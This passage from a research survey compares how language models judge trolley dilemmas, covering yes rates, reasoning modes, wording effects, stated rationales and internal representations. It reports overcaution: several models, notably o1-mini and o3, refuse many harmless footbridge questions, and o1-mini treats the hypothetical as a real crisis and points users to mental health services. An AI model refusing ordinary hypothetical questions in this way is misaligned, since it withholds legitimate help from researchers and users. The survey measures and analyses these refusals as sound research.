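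A model's choices in driving dilemmas are a poor guide to its judgments in trolley cases. GPT-4 chose the larger group almost every time in driving dilemmas but accepted the push far less often than the switch, so a model can strongly prefer saving more lives and still object to some ways of saving them. Driving results do not reliably predict answers to the switch case either. Llama 3.1 8B tended to save the smaller group in driving dilemmas, yet most of its personas diverted the trolley to save five. Small models' answers seem to depend heavily on how a dilemma is presented, which is another reason for caution about the three small models in Hatemo and colleagues' study.

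Larger models come closer to people in the driving dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. It combined the nine effects into a single distance from the human results and found that models ten times as large were about 21% closer on average. Small models also varied more among themselves. The three models that Hatemo and colleagues tested are at the small end of this range, so their odd preference for the loop may not carry over to larger models. But a shorter distance could come entirely from more human-like preferences about age, species or traffic law, so it is not evidence of how a model judges the push.

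## Does reasoning before answering shrink the gap? Studies from 2025 and 2026

o3-mini, the only reasoning model that Engel and colleagues tested, accepted nearly every sacrifice and showed little or no gap between the switch and the footbridge. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so its verdicts might depend more on weighing outcomes and less on a quick reaction to the act, as Greene's dual-process account holds for people who deliberate. If so, reasoning should raise the yes rate in the footbridge case, where it has plenty of room to rise, and the gap should shrink.

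### GPT-4o and o1-mini

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests per case. One prompt named the trolley problem without describing it: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" The other named the footbridge dilemma and asked about pushing the person off the bridge. The model had to answer yes or no and give the number of people who would die, so the researchers could check for misunderstandings.

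| Answer | GPT-4o, switch | GPT-4o, footbridge | o1-mini, switch | o1-mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Discussion without a clear answer | 26.1% | 9.2% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 33.1% |

o1-mini said yes far more often in both cases, which Pfeffer and colleagues call a utilitarian turn. They ask whether models with better logic find it easier to count lives than to respect individual rights, which are harder to turn into a rule. They also raise the possibility that the developers' own moral views had an influence.

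A turn of this kind need not shrink the gap, because both yes rates could rise by the same amount. Whether the gap shrank here depends on which answers go into the total:

| Answers counted | Gap for GPT-4o | Gap for o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.5 points | 59.1 points |
| All except refusals | 42.2 points | 39.4 points |
| Only a clear yes or no | 57.5 points | 32.6 points |

If refusals are included in the total, o1-mini's gap between the switch and the push is almost 18 points larger than GPT-4o's. If refusals are excluded, o1-mini's gap is slightly smaller, because its yes rate is higher than GPT-4o's by 57 points for the switch and 60 points for the push. If answers that discussed the dilemma without deciding are also excluded, o1-mini's gap is 25 points smaller than GPT-4o's.

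Each of these counts depends on an assumption about the refusals. Dropping them means assuming that o1-mini would have split its answers to the refused requests in the same proportions as its answers to the others. But it refused 331 of the footbridge requests and only one of the switch requests, so something about the push triggered the refusals. Pfeffer and colleagues think restrictions on violent content were the likely cause. If so, the refusals do reflect a difference between the two prompts, though perhaps only in how violent they sound.

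A more basic weakness of the comparison is that o1-mini and GPT-4o are different models, so any difference in their training could have produced the result. Pfeffer and colleagues also used only one wording per case, and they present the study as a call for broader research.

### The same question in other words

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3-mini and o3. OpenAI had already retired o1-mini. With the original prompts and 1,000 requests per case, GPT-4o-mini accepted diverting the trolley in 99.2% of answers, the same rate Pfeffer and colleagues found for o1-mini. GPT-4o-mini is not a reasoning model, so a model can do so almost every time without reasoning first.

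All four models had low yes rates in the footbridge case, from 0.1% for GPT-4o to 10.2% for o3. The reasoning models refused most requests, 88.5% for o3-mini and 52.4% for o3.

Himmelreich then sent 100 requests for each of several wordings. One reversed the options to "No or Yes", and the yes rates for the push stayed at 6% or below. Two others addressed more serious concerns about the original prompt. One described the events in full, because naming a famous puzzle might prompt a stock answer, and kept the question "Should I…?". The other still named the case but asked whether the act was "morally permissible", because "Should I…?" reads as a request for advice and might trigger a refusal.

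| Model | Described, "Should I…?": switch / push | Gap | Named, "morally permissible": switch / push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% / 0% | 100 | 99% / 0% | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% / 0% | 100 | 100% / 92% | 8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% / 71% | 29 | 100% / 53% | 47 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 94% / 43% | 51 | 97% / 9% | 88 |

When the case was described, the reasoning models had much smaller gaps than the other two, mainly because they accepted the push more often. o3's slightly lower yes rate for the switch accounts for 6 points of the difference. Refusals had little effect except for o3, which still refused 30% of the footbridge requests. Excluding those refusals reduces its gap from 51 points to about 39. The replication reproduced this part of Pfeffer and colleagues' finding, at least for OpenAI's models.

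The supposed shift in the switch case did not appear with either of these wordings. All four models accepted diverting the trolley in at least 94% of answers, with or without reasoning. Himmelreich concludes that the models give the utilitarian answer by default in that case, and that reasoning makes them do so more consistently when the wording changes.

Reasoning models do not always show a smaller gap. When the question was about permissibility, o3 had a gap of 88 points, not far below GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gap. In the same batch of requests, o3-mini's gap was 98 points with the original wording and 29 with the case described.

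### What the wordings changed

A person might think it permissible to push the man and still not recommend it, and GPT-4o-mini's answers fit that position. It accepted the push in 92% of answers about permissibility, and in 7% or fewer with the other wordings. But its answers are hard to interpret, because when Himmelreich also asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", with yes meaning that the lever should stay where it is, the model still answered yes 91% of the time. It doesn't say yes to everything, since it usually rejected the push, but a bias toward the word "yes" may partly explain why it approved of the switch.

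o3's answers look inconsistent at first. Anyone who should push the man is surely permitted to, yet o3 advised the push in 43% of answers and called it permissible in only 9%. The two wordings differ in more than the question, however, because only one describes the case. No version both described the footbridge and asked about permissibility.

The original wording helps separate the effects of the two changes because it names the case, like the permissibility version, and asks "Should I…?", like the described version. Excluding refusals, o3 accepted the push in 5 of 45 answers to the original question and 9 of 97 answers about permissibility, about a tenth each time. When the prompt described the case and kept the original question, o3 accepted the push in 43 of 70 answers, so the description evidently raised its acceptance rate. For o3-mini, both changes seem to have raised the yes rate,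 though it answered the original question only 14 times out of 100.

A full description could matter for at least two reasons. Himmelreich's version states that the man's body will stop the trolley and that the five will die otherwise, so the push will clearly work. It also leaves out the dilemma's name, which could reduce the influence of some of the verdicts that usually accompany the name in a model's training text. Giving the name and the description together would easily test the second explanation.

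### Refusals and a nine-day drift

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low yes rate in the original switch case to refusals triggered by the request for advice, but refusals can't explain all of it. When the prompt asked "Should *you* pull the lever?", GPT-4o gave a clear answer 97 times out of 100, and 59 of those answers were no. Once the prompt described the case, all 100 answers accepted diverting the trolley.

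The measured gap also depends on what counts as a refusal. Many of GPT-4o's answers began with an apology but went on to discuss the dilemma at length. Following Pfeffer and colleagues, Himmelreich classed these as discussion, which left 137 refusals among the 1,000 switch answers. A stricter rule that counted every such apology as a refusal gave 436. Excluding refusals, GPT-4o's gap is about 35 points under the looser rule and about 54 under the stricter one. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, o1-mini refused 28 of the footbridge requests by responding as if the dilemma were a real crisis and directing the user to mental health services.

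GPT-4o's answers to the original prompt also changed between two sessions that used the same model version and settings. It accepted the switch in 30.3% of answers on 5 March and in 14% on 14 March. The second figure comes from only 100 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop. In each quarter of the first session, the rate was between 30.0% and 30.4%. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model, but did not record the technical field in each response that might have confirmed this.

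Including Pfeffer and colleagues' earlier result, these are three measurements of GPT-4o with the same prompt. The gap was 41.5 points, then 30.2, then 14. Throughout, GPT-4o accepted the push at most once in 1,000 requests, so the gap shrank because the model accepted the switch less often. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more willing to push.

### The same model with thinking off and on

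A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only whether it reasons. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with five models whose reasoning users can turn off or at least reduce. It used 100 moral scenarios, 15 of them trolley problems and related cases. Each model answered each scenario three times per setting, and the majority answer counted as its verdict.

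All five models judged it permissible to pull the lever. With thinking off, they disagreed about the footbridge and the loop:

| Model | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Verdicts changed by thinking, all scenarios | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | No | 1% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | No | 6% | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1% | 532 |
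| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | No | Yes | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | No | Yes | 9% | 2,639 |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model generates.)

In this table, Claude and GPT-5.5 rejected both the push and the loop diversion, which fits a rule against using harm as a means. DeepSeek and Qwen rejected the push but accepted the loop diversion, which fits an objection to personal force or contact, or to the combination of force and using someone as a means. Gemini accepted all three sacrifices, as a model that counted only deaths would. Four of the five models therefore gave the usual human verdicts, accepting the switch and rejecting the push, but apparently not all for the same reason.

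These patterns rest on three answers to a single wording of each case, and Himmelreich's results show how much a different wording can change the answers. They should carry less weight than a gap measured from hundreds of answers.

Thinking changed few verdicts across the whole battery. Madur lists the votes on each disputed scenario only with thinking off, but other published results show that neither Gemini nor Claude changed its verdict on the push. Gemini changed one verdict in 100, on a different trolley scenario. Claude also changed just one, which must have been in the set of paraphrased stories, because its verdicts on one pair of paraphrases agreed with thinking off and disagreed with thinking on. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen changed between six and nine verdicts each, which could include the push.

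On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, thinking somewhat increased agreement, from an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models per scenario to 6.7. Madur warns that this result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. It also doesn't show whether the models moved towards accepting or rejecting a sacrifice. Thinking changed the moral theory that a model named for its answer more often than it changed the answer.

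The study is a weak test of long deliberation because Madur chose light reasoning settings. Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning amount to no more than a sentence or two, so its verdicts may have stayed stable only because it hardly reasoned. Madur could not switch Gemini's reasoning off completely, so its "off" setting still included a little. The two models that reasoned longest also changed the most verdicts, but they differ from the others in too many ways to show that longer reasoning caused the changes.

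### More reasoning, or less bias towards a word?

Reasoning could change how often a model answers yes without changing its moral judgment, by changing how it responds to the form of the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied this in ten models with various amounts of reasoning, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million requests. The dilemmas include sacrifices, omissions and assisted dying, but Huang does not report the switch and the footbridge as a pair.

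Huang asked each model both whether it approved of an act and whether it opposed it. A consistent model that says yes to one question should say no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off was the least consistent, mostly because it favoured the word "no" and partly because it favoured the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, even when letters or symbols replaced the words "yes" and "no".

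To separate such biases from the judgment itself, Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales. The difference between the ratings gives the model's stance, θ, which runs from −1 (firmly against the sacrifice) to 1 (firmly for it). The probability that the model endorses the sacrifice is then

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The bias is m, added when the favoured response endorses the sacrifice and subtracted when it rejects it. The last term, s, measures how gradually the model passes from no to yes as its stance changes.

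The formula explains why a bias can alter the gap instead of cancelling out in the subtraction. In an invented example, a model is drawn to the word "yes" with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. Its stance is 0.8 on the switch and exactly 0 on the push:

| Question | Accepts switch | Accepts push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" (yes accepts) | 100% | 88% | 12 points |
| "Do you oppose?" (no accepts) | 100% | 12% | 88 points |

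The model's stance is the same in both rows. It favours the switch so strongly that the bias has almost no effect there, but it has no strong leaning on the push, so the bias determines the answer. This can happen in any case where a model has no strong leaning. o3-mini's yes rates of 53% and 71% for the push suggest that the footbridge was such a case for that model, at least in those two wordings.

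For Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning shifted the stance by only 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1, but the biases it showed with reasoning off became small. In other models, reasoning changed the biases without removing them. An experiment that compares reasoning with no reasoning in a single yes-or-no format could therefore find a different gap even if the model's view of the push stayed the same. Huang found that when a model stated its decision in free text and another model classified it, the results were close to the numerical ratings. Neither Pfeffer and colleagues nor Himmelreich used such a format.

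*Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, October 2026) tested 14 newer models, including Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, that return a choice with a probability but write out no reasons. Jev accepted the usual switch case, and 11 of the other 13 did so in most of 24 wordings, which agrees with Himmelreich's finding that models don't need to reason first to accept the switch. Landes also tested a footbridge case with the model's own server in place of the man. GPT-6 Luna chose to push the server off in all 48 versions of the prompt, and Jev did in 40. Pushing the server kills no one, so these results can't be compared with the switch results to measure the gap.

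### When models discuss the case first

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed a dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to seek a consensus on how acceptable the act was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

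After discussion, groups of models rated personal harm as more acceptable than single models did. The odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high (a log-odds estimate of 0.594). Ratings of impersonal harm did not change significantly. If the two kinds of dilemma started with a gap like the one between the footbridge and the switch, discussion would have narrowed it by raising the ratings of personal harm.

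All six models showed some increase, with the largest in Google's Gemma 3 and the smallest in GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three. The researchers do not give separate results for the footbridge. They define personal harm as direct and emotionally charged, and give pushing one person to save five as an example. The increase could therefore reflect greater tolerance of force, of using people as a means, or of upsetting acts in general.

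In the solo ratings, QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave personal harm the highest average acceptability rating of the six models, 3.56, compared with 2.66 for GPT-4.1. But Qwen3, the other reasoning model, did not differ significantly from Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5, which are not reasoning models, and it rated personal harm less acceptable than Gemma 3 did. The two reasoning models' results differ, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

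It is also unclear why the discussions raised the ratings. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups became more impartial between people on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the questionnaire that Fraser and colleagues had adapted for Delphi. But in Keshmirian and colleagues' own results table, support for impartial beneficence fell significantly in three models and rose significantly in none, while acceptance of instrumental harm rose in five.

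In one published discussion, two copies of a model considered a parent in occupied territory who must choose which of two children to hand over for lethal experiments, or lose both. The first copy started with a rating of 2. Each copy then praised the other's contribution and mostly repeated or raised its own rating until both reached 6, and one went up to 7 in private. This looks more like mutual encouragement than closer examination of the case, but it is only one example. An experiment to separate these two explanations would need a single model to reason alone for as long as the group talked. A tendency to agree would still not explain why the copies so often settled on a higher rating rather than a lower one.

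## Principle or recitation: stated reasons, altered wording and model internals, 2025 to 2026

Memory could also explain why a model would accept the switch and reject the push. Models are trained on many retellings of both stories, along with the usual verdicts and reasons, so a model might repeat what people say about them without responding to any feature that separates the two cases.

Haas and colleagues describe a "facsimile problem" in *Nature* (2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), tests that score only whether an answer is acceptable are especially vulnerable because an imitation of moral reasoning can pass them.

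### What each account predicts

A model that has learned a distinction should apply it to stories nobody has written about. Suppose water is flooding a mine and will drown five miners. In one version, an engineer can open a gate that sends the water into a side tunnel, where it will drown one miner. In another, she can stop the water only by shoving a miner into the breach to plug it with his body. These versions have the same structure as the switch and footbridge cases, but no trolley, lever or bridge. A model that applies a rule against harm as a means, or against personal force, should accept opening the gate and reject the shove.

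A model that only repeats famous answers has none to repeat for the mine stories, so there is no reason to expect a gap in its judgments. But a gap wouldn't prove that a model was responding to the structure of the dilemma. It might reject the shove because people usually write about shoving people with disapproval. A researcher can rule that out by keeping the famous wording and changing what happens, for instance by replacing the large man on the footbridge with a shop-window dummy.

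| Story | Model applies a distinction | Model repeats famous answers | Model follows the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine stories | Gap | No reason for a gap | Depends on the words |
| Footbridge with a dummy | Accepts the push | Rejects the push | Probably rejects the push |

In Himmelreich's experiment, o3 accepted the push far more often when the prompt described the footbridge case than when it only named it, which fits the idea that the name prompts a stock answer. But Landes found that GPT-6 Luna always pushed its own server off the bridge, so that model does not refuse every push on a footbridge. The size of the gap between the two cases doesn't settle whether a model is applying a rule or reciting an answer, because GPT-4o's yes rates of 100% and 0% on the described cases could come from a strict rule or from perfect recitation.

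Both accounts could also be partly true. A student who learns the means distinction from a textbook chapter on the footbridge may later apply it to other cases, and a model could do the same.

### Reasons before and after the answer

If a model does apply a distinction, its explanations might reveal which one. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected explanations for 640 dilemmas they wrote. In each, a driverless car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The groups have one to five members, who differ in age, gender, fitness and social status. Each ordinary model answered in two ways: by reasoning step by step and then choosing, and by choosing first and then explaining.

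The researchers read about 100 responses and listed 16 rationales. Eight are consequentialist, meaning they appeal to outcomes, such as saving the most lives or the people with the most dependants. The other eight are deontological, such as treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable, following the law or choosing at random. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified and ranked the rationales in each response. On a sample, its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no missed or mistaken labels).

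The balance of rationales in a response is

score = (C − D) / (C + D + O)

where C, D and O are the weighted counts of consequentialist, deontological and other rationales. The first rationale counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. A response that ranks the number of lives first and equality second would score (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.33.

| Average over all models | Reasons, then chooses | Chooses, then explains |
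|---|---|---|
| Balance of rationales (−1 to 1) | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Saves the larger group | 79.2% | 64.1% |

The paper's abstract describes the reasoning before the answer as mostly deontological, but the average score for that reasoning is slightly consequentialist. It falls below zero, on the deontological side, only for dilemmas about gender and social status. The scores do support a shift toward consequentialism in the explanations given after the choice.

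When models reasoned first, they gave relatively fewer consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group more often. The way the reasons are labeled may partly explain this. Equality counts as deontological, yet the models that appealed to it most also tended to save more people. That makes sense, since someone who thinks every life matters equally may conclude that five matter more than one.

Post-training also sometimes moved a model's stated reasons and its choices in opposite directions. Samway and colleagues compared 16 pairs of models before and after training on human or automated preferences between answers. The reasons became more consequentialist in 12 pairs and less so in four. The share of choices that saved the larger group rose in 12 pairs, including three of the four whose reasons became less consequentialist. It stayed the same in three pairs and fell in one.

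Rationales given before the choice correlated more strongly with what models chose than those given after it. The researchers infer that reasoning beforehand is the more faithful guide, although they can't establish that it causes the choice. They also cite earlier evidence that models don't always base their answers on the steps they write out. According to *Position* (2026), a review by Snoswell and colleagues found that researchers assessing models' justifications typically look for inconsistencies and invented facts or collect subjective ratings, without testing whether the reasoning supports the decision.

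These results show that a model's stated reasons can be only loosely related to its choices, but they don't cover the footbridge case. None of the 16 rationales concerns using someone as a means, which doesn't happen in driving dilemmas.

Madur found a similarly loose link between stated theories and verdicts in newer models when comparing their answers with thinking on and off. Along with each verdict, the model had to name the ethical theory behind it, choosing from utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist and other. In all five models, thinking changed the label more often than the verdict. It changed 9% of labels and 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 19% of labels and 8% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.1.

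Thinking may not be responsible for all of those changes. A model has more ways to change its label than its verdict, because there are six labels and only two verdicts. Labels were also less stable than verdicts across three repeats at the same setting. Depending on the model and setting, the label varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict on 0 to 7. Whatever the cause, a model can attach different theories to the same verdict from one run to the next, so the theory it names is a poor guide to what produced the verdict.

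### What "merely as a means" is evidence for

When a model says the push is wrong because it treats the man merely as a means, it gives the standard objection from the philosophical literature. This is good evidence that the model has learned which objection goes with this case, but much weaker evidence that the objection led to the verdict, since the model could have recalled the verdict first or recalled both together. People also give reasons that did not produce their judgments, but they are less likely than a model to be reciting the objection, because they have rarely read hundreds of essays on the footbridge case.

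The justification deserves more weight if it predicts the model's answers to other cases, such as the loop. Claude Opus 4.1 gave this justification for objecting to the push, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected both the push and the loop diversion. These answers are consistent, but they come from different models.

A harder test would be Greene and colleagues' story in which Joe knocks a man off a narrow bridge while running to the switch. The man's body does nothing to save the five, so a model that condemned Joe for using him as a means would be repeating the objection where it doesn't apply.

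### Similar words, different meanings

Changing a few words of a description so that its meaning changes can show whether a model's ratings depend on the wording or on what is described. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, then changed a few words of each, or in one case a single letter.

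The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded acts, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They also queried four models ten times per item. In the instructions, they warned that some descriptions would seem bizarre and that this was not an error.

| Act | Change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
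| Cutting off an elder's beard | To shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release prisoners | Wrongfully → rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for something | Its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps | For stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The rewording changed the sign of people's average rating in 8 of the 30 pairs, but it never changed the sign of GPT-4o-mini's. On average, it moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between original and reworded ratings was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for the model.

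The other models fell in between. GPT-3.5 moved by 0.75 points, Llama 3.1 70B by 1.18 and Centaur by 1.25. Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Despite this training, it followed people little better than the original did.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. This fits GPT-4o-mini well but Llama and Centaur less well. Llama and Centaur responded to many of the changes, and their correlations between original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from the human correlation after correction for multiple tests. Some human averages near zero may also reflect confusion about items such as the reworded one in which a man stops his wife from leaving Earth and meeting aliens.

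The result suggests that a model can match human judgment on the standard footbridge story and still depart from it when a small edit removes the reason not to push. GPT-4o-mini, for example, might well refuse to push even if a dummy replaced the man.

The study doesn't show that it would, because none of its 30 items is a trolley case or asks whether to harm one person to save several. Discussions of trolley cases are also unusual in constantly comparing near-identical stories, so models may have learned to notice small changes there that they overlook elsewhere. All four models were also old by late 2026.

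Models can also make the opposite mistake and change their verdict when the meaning stays nearly the same, as OpenAI's models did when Himmelreich reworded the question. Madur found less of this in newer models. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the battery's ten pairs of paraphrases. A model that follows meaning should be this consistent, but a model that had learned the usual answers to familiar dilemmas could be too, so researchers can learn more about recitation from edits that change the meaning.

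### Principles in the abstract

Another approach is to ask models about general principles, without a story, and compare the answers with their verdicts on cases. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models from 2023 and 2024 the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the questionnaire that Fraser and colleagues adapted for Delphi. Its four statements on instrumental harm allow harming some people for a greater good, and the models rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and asked each ten times to cancel out any preference for particular numbers or positions.

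The human comparison group of 282 people averaged 3.31, which is mild disagreement. Four of the models contradicted themselves too often to give a usable average. Of the other 11, nine disagreed significantly more than people did:

| Respondent | Agreement with instrumental harm |
|---|---|
| People | 3.31 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.97 |
| GPT-4 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.53 |

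Mistral 7B did not differ significantly from people, and the small Yi-6B was more accepting, at 3.72.

Because the questionnaire is published, models might have memorised typical responses to it. Marraffini and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 generate new statements, asked three experts on utilitarianism to vet them, and gave the 90 that passed to nine of the models. The averages were similar to those for the nine original statements. This makes simple memorisation of the originals unlikely, though the new statements imitate them.

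A strong rejection of instrumental harm fits refusing to push the man but not diverting the trolley. One of the four statements is that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Collateral damage is a side effect, so this statement describes the switch case better than the footbridge. GPT-4 averaged 2.04 on the four statements, yet it diverted the trolley every time in Engel and colleagues' study.

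The mismatch doesn't prove that models recite their verdicts on cases. The averages combine the collateral-damage statement with harsher ones, such as one about torture, and GPT-4 may have disagreed mainly with the harsher ones. People are also inconsistent. On average they lean against the statements, but most accept diverting the trolley. Still, a researcher who tried to predict a model's trolley verdicts from the principles it endorses would get the switch case wrong, as Fraser and colleagues did with Delphi.

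### An audit of Llama 3.1 8B

Stated reasons and principles are still part of a model's output. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead examined the model's internal activity on 54 moral prompts, including the lever and the footbridge. A language model consists largely of simple units called neurons, each more active on some text than on other text. The study used Transluce, a platform that supplies an AI-written description of what each neuron responds to.

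For each prompt, the researchers let the model answer and exported a list of the neurons that were unusually active compared with their normal levels, with the most active first. They marked a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "dilemma", excluding cases where the word had an unrelated meaning. Transluce also grouped neurons with similar descriptions into clusters.

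| Measure | Lever | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Listed neurons with an ethics-related description | 5.19% | 5.19% |
| Position of the first such neuron in the list | 4 | 3 |
| Share of clustered neurons in ethics-related clusters | 12.60% | 13.46% |

The two prompts look nearly the same, and their largest clusters were similar, with titles about trains, medicine, mathematics and law. The remaining differences mean little, because changing only the spacing of the lever story also changed the results. In that second run, the first ethics-related neuron was in position 2 instead of 4, and only six of the ten most active neurons were the same.

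Llama may still treat the lever and the footbridge differently. Equal percentages can come from different neurons, and many neurons together could encode a distinction that none of their descriptions mentions. The method is too coarse to show whether the model represents the fact that, on the footbridge, a man's body stops the trolley.

One neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people, was among the ten most active for both of these prompts and for all 31 further trolley variants. Llama may be recognising a familiar type of problem, which recitation would require, but applying a principle to a dilemma would also require recognising one. The list also combines activity from reading the prompt with activity from writing the answer, so the neuron may have responded to mentions of utilitarianism in the model's own answer.

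Of the 31 variants, 15 change how the agent diverts the danger (by bribery, hypnosis or a military order, for example) and 16 change who is on the tracks. Llama recommended intervening in 19 variants, recommended against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11. It clearly recommended sabotaging the rails with a crowbar, but for the ordinary lever it laid out the arguments without choosing. A model repeating the popular verdict should have given its clearest recommendation on the lever. But a model could also have learned from textbooks to give a balanced discussion with no conclusion, and each prompt has only one recorded answer.

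Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may select a frame, such as railways or medicine, within which the model forms its answer. They list other explanations that fit equally well, including word overlap and a simple comparison of five deaths with one. Their study can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no non-moral prompts for comparison and didn't test whether altering neurons changed the verdict.

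### Has anyone found the distinction inside a model?

No published study appears to have located representations of harm as a means, side effects or personal force inside a language model. The closest work concerns broader categories. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a difference between two questions about the same act. One cited a social rule and asked whether the act was acceptable, and the other asked whether it was acceptable in light of the outcomes.

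A model's internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In three small models, Shi found a direction in this space that separated the rule questions from the outcome questions, and another, almost independent of the first, that separated acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. Adding the first direction to the internal state, which is called steering, also changed the model's judgments. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering toward outcomes multiplied the odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by about seven for acceptable acts with a rule question.

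The direction may mostly reflect phrasing. On 32 new questions worded differently from the training examples, it classified only 19 (59.4%) correctly, where guessing would get about half. A hand-made list of keywords got 75%. Shi therefore describes the result as sensitivity to a question's style and does not call it moral reasoning.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Xu and Sun built one steering direction for Kantian ethics, which forbids treating people merely as a means, and another for utilitarianism. A separate model then scored how far each answer applied each theory, from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for one theory, its score rose and the other's fell, shifting the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point relative to each other. Adding either steering direction moved both scores together and hardly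 separated them, and the effects of the two directions differed by at most a few hundredths of a point.

This seems to be because both directions mainly encode a request to apply some ethical theory. The part that distinguished Kant from utilitarianism made up only 5% to 8% of each direction's squared length. A researcher who tested the Kantian direction only against random directions could have wrongly concluded that it controlled Kantian reasoning.

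A direction meant to capture the means distinction would have the same problem if it were built from the footbridge and switch cases, because it would mix harm as a means with force, contact and violent wording. It would be better to use the loop case and the version with a heavy weight behind the man, which differ in little besides causal role. Removing that direction from the model's internal state should make the model more willing to accept the loop diversion, the trapdoor and the push, without changing its judgment of the switch. Removing a direction for personal force, built from the pole and the trapdoor, should change only its judgment of the push. If removing either direction had the same effects, the researcher would have found something more general, such as a reaction to killing.

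## Models told to minimise deaths, and the pull towards inaction, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can try to change a model's priorities by stating in the prompt which principle comes first, without altering the model's internal state. If a model rejects the push only because nobody has told it how much the number of deaths matters, an instruction to minimise deaths should make it judge the push no worse than diverting the trolley.

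Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten models 90 moral dilemmas, with and without such instructions. The models came from seven companies and were small or medium-sized, with 4 to 26 billion parameters. The dilemmas included trolley problems, medical decisions, how to share scarce resources, and choices between people, animals and robots.

### Ranking the rules and scoring the answers

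The instructions take the form of a ranked list of rules. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, had developed these lists to evaluate software agents in a simple grid world. Two of the rankings in CORDA matter most for the footbridge:

- **Utility:** minimise harm to people, then to animals, then to robots.
- **Dual-Process:** avoid direct personal harm to people, then minimise total harm to people, with the same pair of rules for animals and then for robots.

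(The other two rankings add a rule about harm to the agent itself.)

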